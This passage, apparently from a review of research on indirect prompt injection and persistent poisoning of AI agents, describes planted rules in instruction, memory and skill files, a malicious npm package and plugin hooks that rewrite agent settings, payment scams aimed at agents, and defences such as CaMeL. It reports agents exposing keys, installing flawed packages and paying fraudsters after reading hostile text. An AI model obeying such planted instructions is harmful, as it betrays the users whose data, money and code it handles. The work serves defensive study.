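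The user then asked the agent either to add an algorithm to a small program or to give advice on everyday spending. In a longer version, the user made a harmless request in a second session and another request that could set off the rule in a third, with the agent's changes to its files carrying over between sessions. The researchers ran every combination ten times.

| Goal and model | Success in a single test | Longer version, first session | Longer version, last session | Rule still in the files at the end |
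|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expose key: Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Expose key: Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Expose key: GPT-5.2 | 30% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Expose key: GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Install package: Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 80% | 10% | 100% |
| Install package: Opus 4.7 | 90% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Install package: GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Install package: GPT-5.5 | 80% | 80% | 10% | 100% |
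| Promote card: Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Promote card: Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Promote card: GPT-5.2 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Promote card: GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

Each goal used a different file, so the table can't show which goal or which file is more dangerous. It does show that a model can resist one rule and still follow another. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never wrote the code that exposes the key, but they usually installed the flawed package, probably because installing software looks like normal preparation.

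Some of the figures are low for reasons other than resistance. GPT-5.2 accepted the rule about the package but never ran the installation. In one case it copied the rule into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the workspace, and left the installation to the user. Haiku's rate fell to 10% in the last session because the package was already there from the first session.

The rate at which Haiku exposed the key rose from 60% to 100%. The researchers think the model became less suspicious because its own earlier work was now in the project, which made the rule look like an established practice. By then the hostile code was in a program file as well as in CLAUDE.md, so deleting the rule would not have removed the code from the program file.

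Both Claude models may have done well on the credit card partly because the workspace already contained a rule against favouring brands. When they rejected the planted rule, both mentioned that it contradicted the existing one.

### Refusing a rule without removing it

In the longer tests with mixed attacks, the attacks succeeded least often against Opus 4.7, at 18.3% on average, but it left the most planted rules in place. It typically pointed out the credit card rule, ignored it and asked the user whether to delete it. Haiku and GPT-5.2 sometimes deleted the rule themselves and wrote a new one against product promotion.

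Asking the user is reasonable, since few developers would want an agent to delete their instructions whenever it finds them suspicious. But if the user doesn't act on the warning, the rule will load again in the next session. Gadgil and colleagues point out that a later session may use a weaker model, for example because the user is close to a usage limit.

In the tests with mixed attacks, the first rule could cause the second to fail. Opus installed the flawed package in 70 to 80% of first sessions, but never after a session with the login key rule. The researchers suggest that this blatant attack made Opus wary of other planted text. Opus also tended to recognise the credit card rule, but after a session with that rule it still installed the package 70% of the time.

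Ten trials are too few for fine comparisons. GPT-5.5 installed the package in 80%, 80%, 50% and 40% of first sessions in four experiments that seem to have been identical up to that point. A 30-point difference between two models could therefore easily be due to chance.

### Can a hostile document rewrite the file?

All of these tests began with the rule already in place. Gadgil and colleagues had also tried to make the agents write hostile rules into their own files after reading outside content. They found this difficult and concluded that it rarely works, but they describe the attempts only as an initial exploration and give no success rate.

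This seems to conflict with Pulipaka and colleagues' tests of memory tools, in which GPT-5.5 saved up to 99.8% of false memories. One difference is that adding a fact about the user to a memory is routine, while changing a file of rules affects all later work. Gadgil and colleagues suspect that models treat their instruction files as more privileged.

Evidence from skills, which are reusable instructions for particular tasks, makes this explanation less convincing. In *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in tool outputs and counted how often agents then updated their stored state. The agents updated their memories in 84.1% of runs and their skills in 81.3%, even though a skill is closer to a rule than to a fact about the user.

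The studies also differ in which component does the writing. Memory tools and memory managers are built to save information, whereas a coding agent has to decide to edit a file. This difference may be smaller than it looks, because Gadgil and colleagues' workspace included instructions for the agents to keep their files up to date.

The most important difference is probably the attacker's effort. With a simple payload, GPT-5.5 saved only 4.2% of the false memories in Pulipaka and colleagues' conversation tests. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to plant false memories by email. The full attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% on Anthropic's Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6. OpenClaw keeps its memory in plain-text files, so storing state in files does not in itself protect against this attack.

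The failed attempts in *Bad Memory* are therefore weak evidence that instruction files are hard to poison. A fair comparison would try the same strong payload on a memory tool and an instruction file in the same agent. Neither Gadgil and colleagues nor Pulipaka and colleagues did this.

### Rules in skills, facts in conversations

*Plant, Persist, Trigger* also compares what planted text does in different kinds of storage. Li and colleagues ran seven models through 1,896 cases with simulated tools. In most of these cases, an agent read hostile text during one request, and the text stayed in the conversation history, a memory or a skill, where a later, harmless request could trigger it. For comparison, the researchers also tested attacks meant to work within a single request. The table gives average success rates.

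| Planted text | Single request | Conversation history | Memory | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to act later | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| An instruction to get missing details from the user, then act | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| A false fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

Injected instructions worked best in skills, which normally contain directions for the agent, and false facts worked best in the conversation history. This suggests that a malicious rule may be particularly effective in a file like CLAUDE.md, although the researchers did not test such a file.

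The averages combine widely different results across models and storage locations. Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out 92.6% of the delayed instructions stored in skills but only 25.3% of those in memory. Llama 3.3 70B carried out none of those in skills but 42.0% of those in the conversation history.

An attack that fails at first may still work later. When the researchers gave Qwen3.5-Plus another chance in a new session, the success rate for delayed instructions it had saved in memory rose from 41.0% to 85.6%. The rate for those saved in skills barely changed, from 27.2% to 28.6%. They also reproduced the attack in OpenCode, a real coding agent, with working file, database and web tools. It succeeded about 40% of the time on each of two models.

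### Changing the files without the model

An attacker who can run a program on the developer's computer doesn't need to persuade the model to write anything. Researchers at Cisco demonstrated this on Claude Code with a malicious npm package. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), an April interview with one of the researchers, calls the method MemoryTrap. It worked as follows:

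1. The user asked Claude Code to set up a project. Claude offered to install the packages the project needed, and the user agreed.
2. npm lets a package run its own script during installation. The malicious package's script overwrote Claude Code's memory files for every project on the computer.
3. The script also changed a global setting so that a command ran before each of the user's prompts and added text to the context.
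4. A further change turned memory loading back on whenever the user started Claude Code, in case the user had switched it off.

The version of Claude Code that Cisco tested put the first 200 lines of each memory file in the system prompt. When the researchers asked the poisoned agent where to store a secret access key, it recommended putting the key directly in the project's shared code and gave no warning.

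Anthropic responded in Claude Code 2.1.50 by removing these memories from the system prompt. This lowered their authority, but Claude Code still loads its notes at the start of each conversation, and a script can still change them. Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the user and any script running as the user, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

This position is partly right, because a malicious script can already steal files or install other software. But if the script also poisons the memory, the bad advice can remain after the user removes the package, and a virus scanner may not flag a text file that recommends poor security practices.

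Skills can deliver the same kind of attack. In February, the security company Snyk (2026) scanned 3,984 skills from two public collections and confirmed that 76 were malicious. Its headline figure of 1,467 malicious payloads counts every skill with a security flaw, even an accidental one such as a password left in the text. *ClawdPwned*, another audit, found 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556. Both rates are about 1.9%, but the audits probably overlap, since they name some of the same publishers.

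It is less clear how many of these skills poison memory. Gadgil and colleagues cite Snyk's audit as documenting a campaign that did so, but in the audit Snyk warns only that malicious skills can alter two of OpenClaw's files, SOUL.md and MEMORY.md, and gives no count. *ClawdPwned* names one skill that poisons an agent's memory. In a separate article, Snyk reports that attackers targeted the same two files in a three-day campaign in January 2026. Most of the confirmed harm from skills, however, is theft of passwords and keys.

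### Hooks that arrive in an update

The setting that Cisco's script changed was a hook, a command that the application runs automatically at a certain event, such as the start of a session or a file edit. Hooks run without a request from the model, which may receive no indication that they ran. In *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (September 2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues studied what happens when a harmless plugin gains hostile hooks in a later update. In Claude Code, an updated plugin could load three new hooks without notifying the user or asking for approval. Tool servers that change their descriptions after installation have a similar weakness.

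The researchers tested 40 attacks on seven agent applications with various models, in a total of 1,000 runs. The attacks achieved their full effect in 77.0% of runs, ranging from 52.5% on Claude Code to 92.5% on HERMES. No application explicitly blocked an attack. With Claude Code, OpenClaw and Codex, the choice of model made almost no difference. The test began with the update already installed, so it does not show how many people would install such a plugin.

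They also compared hooks that act directly with hooks that only add a poisoned description to the context and leave the decision to the model. The direct hooks succeeded in 46 of 50 cases and the indirect ones in 28. The researchers attribute the gap to the model's role, but the hook never ran in 12 of the 22 indirect failures, so the model's decisions can account for at most ten.

The researchers scanned the plugins with Microsoft Defender and two sets of rules they had configured, which together missed 47.5% of the 40 malicious samples. Defender detected none, and the rule sets detected 19 and 20. The researchers had reported their findings to the affected companies and were waiting for replies when they published the paper.

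### When nobody is attacking

An agent can also damage its own instructions during ordinary use. Suppose a user tells it not to ask for confirmation while it tidies one folder. If the agent saves this as a general preference, it may later delete something important without asking. Xu, Du and colleagues call this "unintended long-term state poisoning" in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026).

They tested OpenClaw with four models, using simulated conversations of 24 turns about everyday tasks. After each conversation they examined the changes to the agent's files and rated them from 0 to 3 on three dangers: acting without permission, using tools too freely and skipping safety checks. The harm score for one file is:

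harm = weight × (permission + tools + autonomy) / 3

The weight is 3 for core memory and instruction files, 2 for files about the user or the agent's identity, and 1 for short-term notes. A change to the core memory file that rates 2 for permission, 0 for tools and 1 for autonomy scores 3 × (2 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 3. A conversation's score is the sum of the scores for all the files changed during it.

Ordinary conversations scored between 3.90 and 6.66 on average, depending on the model. Adding a single prompt injection to the same conversations made little difference. With Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.7, the ordinary conversations scored slightly higher than the average of the four injected versions. Most of the risky changes seem to have come from the everyday requests, although the injections may also have been weak.

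The score measures what the agent wrote, not what it later did, so it may overstate the danger. When seven people reviewed 40 of the changes, the score flagged 87% of those that the majority considered risky, but it often rated minor changes too severely. The test conversations were synthetic, and some followed scenarios in which requests for confirmation gradually decline. Conversations based on 50 real chats produced lower scores, but every model still made some risky changes.

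A filter for hostile text could not solve this problem, because there is none to detect. A defence has to judge whether the user would want a given change to the files.

### Review, version control and write protection

Xu and colleagues built such a defence, StateGuard, in which other models check each change after a conversation and undo the dangerous ones. Its most effective version reduced the average harm score to between 0.03 and 0.14 and cost less than half a cent per conversation. But StateGuard's versions also reversed 48 to 61% of the harmless changes, so the agent would lose roughly half of what it had correctly learned. The researchers suggest asking the user about doubtful changes instead. This would preserve more of the learning, but users may stop reading the questions if they are frequent and concern harmless notes, as they may with warnings about changed tool descriptions.

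A selective check on changes before the agent saves them is less disruptive but may miss more. In *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, a monitor that examined tool outputs and blocked unsafe updates to memories and skills cut the average attack success rate across four models from 31.8% to 16.4%.

Li and colleagues recommend that the application ask for approval of each new or changed hook. This shouldn't hinder agents much, because they don't normally need new hooks to learn a user's preferences.

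Version control, which records each change to a project's files and lets developers restore earlier versions, also restricts the agent little. The agent can keep editing its instructions, but somebody has to review the changes later for this to work. Version control also wouldn't cover the memory files and settings that Cisco's script changed, because they are in the user's home folder, not the project. And restoring CLAUDE.md would not remove the code that Haiku had already copied into a program.

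Preventing the agent from writing to its instruction files gives stronger protection, but the user then has to record every lesson by hand. The block must also cover other programs running under the user's account, or a malicious package could still change the files. An organisation can install a centrally managed CLAUDE.md in a system folder, which ordinary programs usually can't modify. This suits company-wide rules better than one developer's preferences.

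Gadgil and colleagues recommend explicit review of changes to the most influential files, such as CLAUDE.md and general behaviour files. They also recommend limiting updates to memory files and checking them more strictly at the start of every session. Under their proposal, files of background knowledge could still supply facts but not override safety rules. Reviewing the influential files would have made the rules about the login key and the credit card harder to plant. The rule about the flawed package might still have got through, because it was in a knowledge file and looked like an ordinary technical preference, which the agent is supposed to learn.

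## Planted instructions found on the open web

Researchers carried out most of the attacks described so far. The exceptions, such as the routers that injected malicious code and the companies that tried to plant recommendations in assistants' memories, don't show how common indirect injection is. Attempts are easiest to count on the public web, because anyone can search it. Groups that searched it in 2026 found thousands of instructions addressed to AI systems. Most seem to be jokes, self-promotion or objections to automated copying, and very few are attempts to steal anything.

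### A search of 1.2 billion addresses

Khodayari and colleagues published the most detailed count in April 2026. They used about half of the October 2025 collection from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). Running an AI classifier over that many pages would have cost too much, so they compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and searched for those.

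The researchers found 27,860 matches. A tutorial about prompt injection can contain the same phrases as an attack, so they reviewed the matches, taking similar ones in groups, and kept those that served as instructions to a machine. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

The researchers found 12,075 cases among 1.2 billion addresses and added 3,312 from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. The paper's abstract gives the total of 15,387 alongside the 1.2 billion addresses, although the added cases didn't come from those addresses. The added cases help show what injections look like, but not how common they are.

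The count is a minimum. The search would have missed unusual wording, most other languages, text inside images, pages behind a login, and sites that show the instruction only to AI visitors. But page counts overstate the number of people involved, because one site can repeat the same text on every page. 54 templates accounted for 95% of all cases.

In 81% of the Common Crawl cases, the site's own operator had planted the text. Outsiders planted the rest, with contributors, such as people posting job advertisements, accounting for 18% and commenters for 2%. The text also tends to stay up. Among pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection.

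### Jokes, protests and a few attempts at theft

The researchers grouped similar instructions and identified each group's purpose. An instruction can have more than one purpose, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Aim | Share of 15,387 injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it write nonsense | 58% | 1,864 |
| Stop it from reusing content or personal information | 27% | 1,795 |
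| Make an AI visitor reveal itself | 20% | 245 |
| Override its task for no clear purpose | 17% | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 10% | 139 |
| Obtain confidential data | 0.1% | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and content protection as defensive. But the host counts for the two kinds add up to far more than the total of 2,042, so at least 1,617 hosts must have had both. Site owners therefore probably planted many of the instructions to write nonsense in order to spoil the data for companies that copy their sites.

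Only 13 injections were attempts to obtain confidential data. Nine of these targeted the system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions, and four targeted secrets such as access keys. Another 157 contained destructive commands, such as deleting files or database tables, and 48 promoted a job candidate. The researchers based their categories on what they found, and none is for payment fraud.

Almost all the injections (99%) told the model to abandon its current task. About 43% also used jailbreak language, 19% claimed authority or urgency, and 18% dictated the form of the answer. The 99% figure is less informative than it looks because many of the search phrases were instructions to drop earlier instructions. Injections that planted a false fact or made a polite request suited to the page would rarely have matched the search.

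About 87% of the injections were invisible to human readers. Invisibility is a useful warning sign for a filter, but it doesn't prove bad intent, since a message to scrapers doesn't need to be visible to people.

Google (2026) found a similar mixture in several monthly Common Crawl snapshots, each with two to three billion pages. Its Gemini model sorted the suspicious pages, and people then checked the results. The planted instructions included pranks that changed an assistant's tone, advice on how to summarise a page, search promotion, and a trap that sent AI visitors to a page that never finished loading. Google found few attempts to steal data, and the example it published was a site owner's experiment.

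The category Google considers malicious grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands.

### Prevalence, exposure and success

A count of planted pages measures prevalence. Exposure means that an agent reads the planted text, and success means that the agent acts on it. As with poisoned documents, the number of successes is the number of readings times the share in which the agent obeys. The number of planted pages therefore matters only because it affects how often agents read the instruction.

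Suppose that 10,000 obscure pages tell AI visitors to write nonsense, while one other page tells agents to pay for a fake software licence. The owner of that page has pushed it to the top of the search results for a common programming error. With invented rates, a month might look like this:

| | Obscure pages | Promoted page |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with the instruction (prevalence) | 10,000 | 1 |
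| Times an agent reads it (exposure) | 40 | 2,000 |
| Share of readings in which the agent obeys | 2% | 5% |
| Times an agent obeys (success) | about 1 | 100 |

A survey of the web would find 10,000 pranks and might miss the scam altogether, although the scam succeeded about 100 times as often.

Exposure is probably lower than the page counts suggest. Khodayari and colleagues found lower injection rates among the 10,000 most popular sites than among those ranked between 100,000 and one million. About half of all the injections were in HTTP headers, the metadata a server sends with a page. A model reads these only if the application passes them on.

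There is little direct evidence on what agents read. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, published in August 2026, reports that AI tools installed suspicious code inside company networks. Researchers had found references that nobody had claimed, and that criminals could therefore exploit, in llms.txt files on 120 domains. Sites write these files for AI tools. This suggests that working agents act on text from the web, but the report describes a weakness and does not count attacks.

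### Whether the planted text works

Khodayari and colleagues tested how often the injections worked by asking 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of them. Each model received every page in four forms: plain text, HTML code, the server's full response including headers, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%.

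Models followed the planted instructions 3.9% of the time when they received the page as plain text, 1.1% with HTML or a snapshot, and 0.2% with the full response. Plain text removes the formatting that would show that a passage was hidden, so the instruction looks like part of the article. The 0.2% rate is partly misleading, since 26% of the full-response runs failed, mainly because the pages were too long for some models.

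Small models were the most vulnerable, following the injected instructions 8% of the time with plain text. The two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, followed them in only five of 800 runs and pointed out the injection in a quarter of all 800. In six runs across the whole test, a model identified the malicious instruction but still followed it.

These rates are much lower than those in many laboratory attacks, including the tests of poisoned document collections, probably partly because most of the text came from pranksters and annoyed site owners who had little need to make it work. The test covered only summaries by models without tools, so it didn't measure how often an agent would send money or delete a file. The results are good evidence that typical web injections rarely worked on the models of early 2026, but weak evidence of how often a skilled attacker would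 succeed.

### Pages that ask agents for money

In July 2026, the security company Zscaler described a more serious attempt in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. A website posed as documentation for a piece of software, and its operator had filled it with search terms so that an agent looking for help with an error might find it. In text hidden from people, the operator told the agent that the error would go away once it bought a $3 licence, by card or in cryptocurrency. The buyer would receive a fake key. People who opened the page saw the same payment options, so the scam didn't depend on agents alone.

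Zscaler gave an agent browsing and payment tools, with no spending limit, and ran it in a sandbox with no real money. The agent paid when running on four of the 26 models (15%), two of them Meta Llama models and two Google Gemini models. Zscaler doesn't state how many times it ran each model, so the share of attempts that ended in payment is unknown. A spending limit or a request for confirmation might have prevented some of the payments.

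A second site impersonated a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings and called itself the authoritative source in hidden text. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site when the pages it had to compare did not include the genuine one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given only the fake page. None of the 26 models accepted the fake site when they could also read the genuine one. An agent that looks up a company's known address before trusting a search result would have much the same advantage.

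Zscaler writes that these tests demonstrate "measurable real-world impact". The sites were real, but the payments took place in Zscaler's sandbox. Zscaler sells protection against such sites, and its post names the product feature that detects them.

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, had already found attempts to make agents spend money. Its March 2026 report, *Fooling AI Agents*, describes hidden instructions to make a donation, buy running shoes, subscribe to a paid plan and send $5,000 to an attacker's account. The shoe site is also on Zscaler's list of sites linked to the fake licence, so the two reports partly describe the same operation and are not fully independent evidence.

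Unit 42 rates severity by the action requested, not by the likelihood of success. It therefore rates instructions to wipe a computer as "critical", even though Google thought the simple ones it found were unlikely to succeed and attributed most such text to experiments or pranks. Unit 42's most elaborate case was a scam advertisement, found in December 2025, with hidden text telling an AI reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this working on a reviewer in actual use. Its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells products that detect injections, and Unit 42's report lists them.

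### One per cent of what?

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) states that detections of long malicious payloads rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts the company's security product observed. This figure seems to show a far bigger problem than the results of Khodayari and colleagues, who found an injection on about 0.0008% of pages.

The two figures measure different things. Check Point counted text sent to or from AI applications, which is closer to exposure than to prevalence. It counted detections rather than successful attacks, and those detections may include false alarms and customers' own security tests. The accompanying chart shows separate rates for short and long payloads, so the 1% may apply only to long prompts.

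Check Point also did not observe where the text came from. It inferred indirect injection from the text's length, because payloads in documents and web pages tend to be longer than those that people type. This is plausible, but Check Point notes that agents were processing more long content from outside sources over the same period. Longer prompts also give a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. The rise is consistent with an increase in attacks, but a change in how customers use AI could explain some of it.

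Check Point's report cites the 15,300 injections found by Khodayari and colleagues as a sign that such attacks have reached "routine use". That phrase fairly describes planting text on web pages, but not stealing data, which only 13 of those injections attempted. Check Point, like the other security companies, benefits when customers see the threat as urgent.

### Tools for sale, but no known victim

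Criminals appear to be interested in indirect injection. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, reports that the security company Proofpoint saw people on closed criminal forums developing and advertising tools for it. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the tools hide instructions in PDFs, emails, web pages and calendar invitations, and cost $150 a month. Further coverage in August, including Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, drew on Proofpoint's research, so it adds no independent confirmation.

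An advertisement for an injection tool shows that someone expects to find buyers, not that the tool works. Check Point describes how the market for chatbots built for criminals grew, then shrank as buyers came to doubt the chatbots' quality. The market for injection tools could shrink for the same reason, or the tools could improve as more agents gain access to money and accounts.

None of these reports identifies a person or company that lost money because an agent obeyed text on a web page. Zscaler came closest to looking for victims when it checked the cryptocurrency wallet used in the licence scam. SC Media reports that the wallet had received payments, but none for the small amount the site requested. Zscaler thinks the money may have come from earlier attacks.

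Even so, OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists financial losses among the results of the two campaigns. The summary is marked as AI-generated, and Zscaler's own report records no such losses. Anyone who counts incidents from such databases could record a sandbox test as a theft.

Some victims may never notice the theft. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the attackers may have chosen small payments to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. A user who sees a $3 software charge and a message from the agent that it has fixed the error has little reason to investigate. The lack of known victims is therefore weak evidence that there are none, but it gives good reason to doubt that such thefts are already common.

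## Defences and how they fare against attackers who know them

A defence is best tested against an attacker who knows how it works and adapts to it. In the router experiments, for example, a filter caught every altered command when the attacker didn't know about it, but none once the attacker did. The failure of most instructions planted on the public web is weaker evidence that defences work, because few of the people who wrote those instructions had much reason to make them succeed.

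Corpus controls, pinned tool descriptions, signed responses and records of where memories came from each protect one component. For more general protection, developers can train the model to rank the sources of its instructions, mark or screen untrusted text, or limit what the model can do after reading it. The first two are meant to make injections fail, while the third is meant to limit the harm from those that succeed.

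### Training the model to rank its sources

OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by rewarding them for following higher-ranking rules. StruQ, an academic method summarised in Han's *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026), uses special tokens to separate the prompt from the data, then fine-tunes the model to resist instructions in the data.

In this kind of training, a developer might generate thousands of emails that contain planted instructions and reward the model for summarising them without obeying those instructions. The developer hopes the model will learn the general rule and apply it to attacks it has never seen. If it does, the supplier's email appears in the morning summary like any other, and neither the application nor the user has to do anything differently.

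Only someone who can change the model's weights can train it this way, and they have to repeat the training for each new model. Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, point out that this excludes most companies that use commercial models, since they have no access to the weights. These companies depend on how well the provider has trained the model.

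More capable models don't seem to acquire this resistance automatically. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, combined 40 long tasks with 56 attack scenarios and tested 19 models in 41,824 attack runs. A substantial share of the attacks worked, greater capability alone did not make a model more robust, and models rarely refused explicitly.

### Marking and screening untrusted text

Developers who can't retrain a model can still change its input. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from its instructions. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, in case the model is no longer following it. Both add only a few words to each request.

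Han tested a variant in which the application labels a whole channel, such as tool results or messages from other agents, instead of individual passages. In separate experiments on messages from other agents, tool results and memories, labelling untrusted content markedly improved the models' recognition of malicious content. Han's study was meant mainly to demonstrate a way of measuring defences, not to test them against the strongest attacks, so it doesn't show how well labels would work against a determined attacker.

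Screening looks for planted instructions before the model sees them, usually with a classifier like the one the EchoLeak email got past. *INFUSE* found that classifiers built to keep chat conversations safe worked poorly on instructions embedded in an agent's environment. Kashyap and colleagues cite tests in which disguised instructions evaded commercial filters up to 100% of the time, and the target model still understood and followed them. David C is especially wary of blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

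In the 56 scenarios of the *INFUSE* benchmark, stricter instructions to the model were the most effective single defence, although their effect on ordinary work varied between models. In the memory experiments, an adaptive attack undid much of the benefit of a carefully refined warning on Kimi K2.6.

### What happens when the attacker adapts

Researchers often test defences on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace for agents. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced it with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes four settings: office work with email and files, banking, travel booking and team chat on Slack. (It counts over 900 combinations of task and attack, probably because the benchmark has grown.)

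Each test pairs an innocent request, such as summarising unread mail, with an attacker's goal, such as sending the user's calendar to an outside server. The attacker's text is planted where untrusted text would normally appear, such as in the body of an email. When the agent has finished, a program checks whether the harmful action, such as a money transfer, took place. AgentDojo also gives the agent the attacker's goals as ordinary requests. Without this check, an agent that can't operate the banking tool would look secure.

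A low attack success rate on AgentDojo's stock attacks is limited evidence that a new defence works. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of automated attacks on agents, points out that a fixed set of attacks measures robustness only to that set, and that real attackers can change their text.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, using attacks adapted to each defence's design. They found these attacks through automated search and a contest with more than 500 human participants. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

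AgentDojo's stock attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The human participants also found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without defences of this type, which suggests that the defences barely constrained the attackers.

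The 90% figure does not predict how often a criminal would succeed against a particular company. Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored cost, gave themselves ample computing power and in some tests assumed full access to the model's internals. They also used different benchmarks for different defences, so their results can't be used to rank the defences. The study does provide strong evidence that a near-zero attack success rate against fixed attacks reveals very little about a defence. It did not test CaMeL, the best-known defence in the third group.

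An attack success rate also doesn't show why the other attacks failed. Han separates four outcomes: the model refuses, the model starts to comply and then stops, the model complies but the application blocks the action, or the attack succeeds. Two assistants could both have a 5% attack success rate, one because its model nearly always refuses and the other because the application usually blocks a model that always obeys. Han's breakdown would show the second assistant's developers that they are relying on a single barrier. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents another adaptive method, drawn from a study of 14 models, that isolates one variable at a time.

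Many defences have not been tested this way. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources and found 660 claims that a particular safeguard addresses a particular attack. The sources had directly tested only 278 of these claims (42%), and strong protection was uncommon. In April, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) found that none of the benchmarks it surveyed covered attacks that build up across sessions. Several studies have begun to cover these attacks, including the memory study that Pulipaka and colleagues published a month later.

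### CaMeL, step by step

Defences in the third group assume that an attacker will sometimes control what the model writes. In April 2023, Willison proposed an assistant with two models, one that plans and never reads untrusted text, and another that reads it but has no tools. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), published in 2025, builds on this design. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) calls it the first credible defence he has seen that doesn't rely on adding more AI.

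Suppose a user asks the email assistant to list the bills due this week and send the list to their accountant. One of the emails is from the supplier and contains a hidden instruction to send the supplier a copy. CaMeL would handle the request roughly as follows:

1. The planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the emails, has the bills extracted, looks up the accountant in the user's contacts and sends the list.
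2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. It fetches the emails and labels them as coming from outside.
3. The second model, called the quarantined model, reads the emails and returns a list of bills. The interpreter stores the list under a name that the program can refer to. The planning model never sees what is in it.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. A value derived from others inherits their labels, so the list counts as untrusted because it came from the emails. The accountant's address counts as trusted because it came from the user's contacts.
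5. Before sending the message, the interpreter checks a policy. In this case, the policy might require a trusted recipient who is allowed to read the user's bills. The accountant qualifies, so the interpreter sends the list. If the check had failed, it would have refused or asked the user.

The supplier receives nothing, because the program has no step that sends a second copy and the quarantined model cannot add one or send mail itself. This holds even if the hidden instruction completely takes over the quarantined model.

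The labels matter more if the user says that the accountant's new address is in a recent email. The quarantined model then has to extract the address, and a planted instruction could make it return the supplier's address instead. CaMeL's developers pointed out this weakness in Willison's original design, where the program would have used the wrong address. CaMeL labels the address as untrusted, so the interpreter can stop the message or ask the user about it.

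However, the labels protect only what the policy checks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models an email task in which the policy requires a trusted subject line and body but allows an untrusted recipient. The check passes, and the message goes to an address taken from an untrusted email. An attacker might therefore be able to choose who receives such a message, though not change its contents.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check to CaMeL that examines the whole program before it runs. CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it, so a long task may fail at the last step after using a lot of time and computation. CaMeL also has no natural way to express a rule such as "every ticket that is opened must eventually be closed". CaMeLoT translates the program into a diagram of all the steps it could take and tests the diagram against such rules. If a path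 breaks a rule, CaMeLoT shows that path to the planning model so that the model can try again. Because CaMeLoT simplifies loops, it may reject some safe programs.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in tests on AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of ordinary tasks. A low attack success rate is better evidence for CaMeL than it would be for spotlighting, because CaMeL's protection does not depend on how the planted text is worded. But AgentDojo mainly checks whether a harmful action took place, so its results are much weaker evidence about the attacks that CaMeL leaves possible.

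### What CaMeL leaves open

As Nikolaou and colleagues explain, an injection that reaches the quarantined model can still change the value the model returns. The supplier's email could make the model report that a bill is due today when nothing is due for weeks. CaMeL would then send the false list to the right accountant, who might pay the bill early. If the user had asked only for an on-screen summary, CaMeL might have no consequential tool call to check. A supplier who lied about the date would get the same result without an injection.

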